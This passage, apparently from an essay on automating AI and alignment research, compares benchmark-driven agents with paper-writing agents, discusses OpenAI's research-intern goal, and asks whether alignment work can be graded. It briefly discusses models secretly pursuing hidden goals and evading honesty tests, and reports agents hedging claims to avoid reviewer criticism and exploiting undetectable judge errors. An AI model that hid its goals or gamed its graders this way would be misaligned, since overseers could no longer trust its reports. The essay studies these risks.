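|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Reduce a known failure |
| Who chose the tests | The agent | The researchers |
| Feedback | Reviews of whole drafts | A score for every method |
| Attempts | One paper per question | Roughly 150 methods per failure |
| Result | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten failures |

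Neither study trained the agents' weights, and both used the same model for their main experiments, so the tasks and harnesses probably explain most of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had done much of the hard research before the agents began. Earlier researchers had noticed each failure, agreed on what counts as an example and written test cases. Chen and colleagues then checked the benchmarks and chose several from different sources for each failure. Using several mattered because when the agents optimized against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

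A builder could do similar work for the TabPFN question by collecting datasets on which accuracy fell and others on which it didn't, and holding some back for the final test. The score could be the chance that the alarm ranks a harmful change above a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.50 on this measure, and the agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones. A grader that used real data would have exposed this weakness on the first day.

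In the converted task, the agent would no longer have to decide which data make a fair test, which was one of the things it did worst. It also wouldn't have to explain why its method suits this type of model in particular, because an unexplained alarm would score just as well. To make a research question gradable, a builder therefore has to make some of the research decisions in advance.

The two studies also set very different standards for success, and many good methods would never earn a conference paper. Running Chen and colleagues' harness on the converted TabPFN task would show how much of the gap comes from the missing score.

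### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI divides its goals for automated research in a similar way. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the intern goal and made strong progress toward the 2028 goal.

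OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and experiment with less human input or supervision. Moving from intern to researcher would then depend on choosing research questions, the skill that current environments seem to teach least.

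OpenAI's measurements of its own progress cover gradable work best. An AI classifier decides whether an agent completed a researcher's request. The published success rates exclude requests with an uncertain outcome, which is more likely for open-ended work. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This fits the argument, but a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

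### Can anyone build environments for alignment research?

Chen and colleagues' results show that some alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, already fits into an environment. People disagree about whether the rest can fit too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) treats evaluation as a central obstacle. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Laboratories could automate much of that work first and use the results to help automate conceptual research, such as deciding what a safety experiment measures.

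The plan depends on separating empirical from conceptual work. One critic in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replies that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual thinking. The critic had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals and found very different published numbers. More data alone wouldn't settle such a conflict, because someone first has to work out what each number measures. If this is right, even an empirical environment needs tasks in which the agent has to question the measurement.

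Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe the final product of alignment research as an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers can't safely test that estimate by deploying the model and waiting. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

Suppose a laboratory estimates a 20% chance that a model has hidden goals, and then ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model has none. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 1 in 236,000. If all ten rely on the same assumption and together amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to about 8%. An environment can't reward the right answer, because nobody knows how much the papers overlap or whether the model has hidden goals.

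Training on an easier substitute task has a similar weakness. Developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then design better ones. But if those tests all miss one kind of dishonesty, the reward won't account for it either.

Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless suggest several research projects that a builder could turn into environments. An agent could work on a problem that people solved after the model's training data ended, so the builder has an answer that isn't in that data. It could forecast groups of related events, which would test whether it recognizes overlapping evidence. It could also search a collection of papers for errors that another agent planted.

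Chen and colleagues also propose a way to grade some choices of research problem. A forecaster would get information about one generation of models and predict which new failures appear in the next. An environment builder could use past generations, for which many of the answers are known. But only a few generations exist, and the grader would penalize a correct prediction of a failure that nobody has discovered yet.

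### Broader training, better judges and human direction

One reply to the gradability argument is that a wide enough range of tasks will teach general research skill. Falck and colleagues expect this because of earlier work on agents trained in large and varied collections of tasks, and Faraday's modest lead on papers from unfamiliar fields gives this some support. Bowkis and colleagues accept that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. But people can judge writing fairly well, so that success is weak evidence about performance on tasks where people's judgement is wrong. It is also impossible to measure how well a skill has transferred to a task that nobody can grade.

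Greenblatt takes a middle position. He expects models to do better on easily verified tasks than in real work, but still expects them to be very useful once they do well on long verified tasks.

Better judges could reward rigour directly. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. Like the human expert, it pointed out that the six failed signals in the TabPFN paper don't prove that no signal can work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A builder would first have to test the reviewer on a mix of good and bad papers.

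The agents mostly responded to the criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until little remained to object to. A judge that only subtracts points for unsupported statements would reinforce this, so the rubric also has to reward progress on the original question. Even then, training would tend to leave errors that the judge can't detect.

People could also keep choosing the questions and leave the rest to agents. Chen and colleagues propose a version of this in which people select or build the benchmarks and refine the most promising methods. Their results suggest that human direction matters less once a benchmark exists. Agents did no better in 30 runs that started from researchers' ideas than in runs where the agents chose their own direction.

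Even when people stay in charge, cost pushes them towards measurable work. At the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues report, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 plus GPU time. One researcher developing an idea for eight hours at $150 per hour costs $1,200. A manager comparing the two projects would see hundreds of tested methods against a single untested idea, and would have good reason to fund more of the work that has a benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain, and Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

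A laboratory could counter this by reserving part of its researchers' time and computing budget for problems without a benchmark. Some of that effort should go into building the missing benchmarks, since each one would let agents work on a problem they now handle badly. The laboratory would need to judge these researchers differently from the agents, because a year spent finding out that a safety property can't yet be measured wouldn't show up as progress on any leaderboard.
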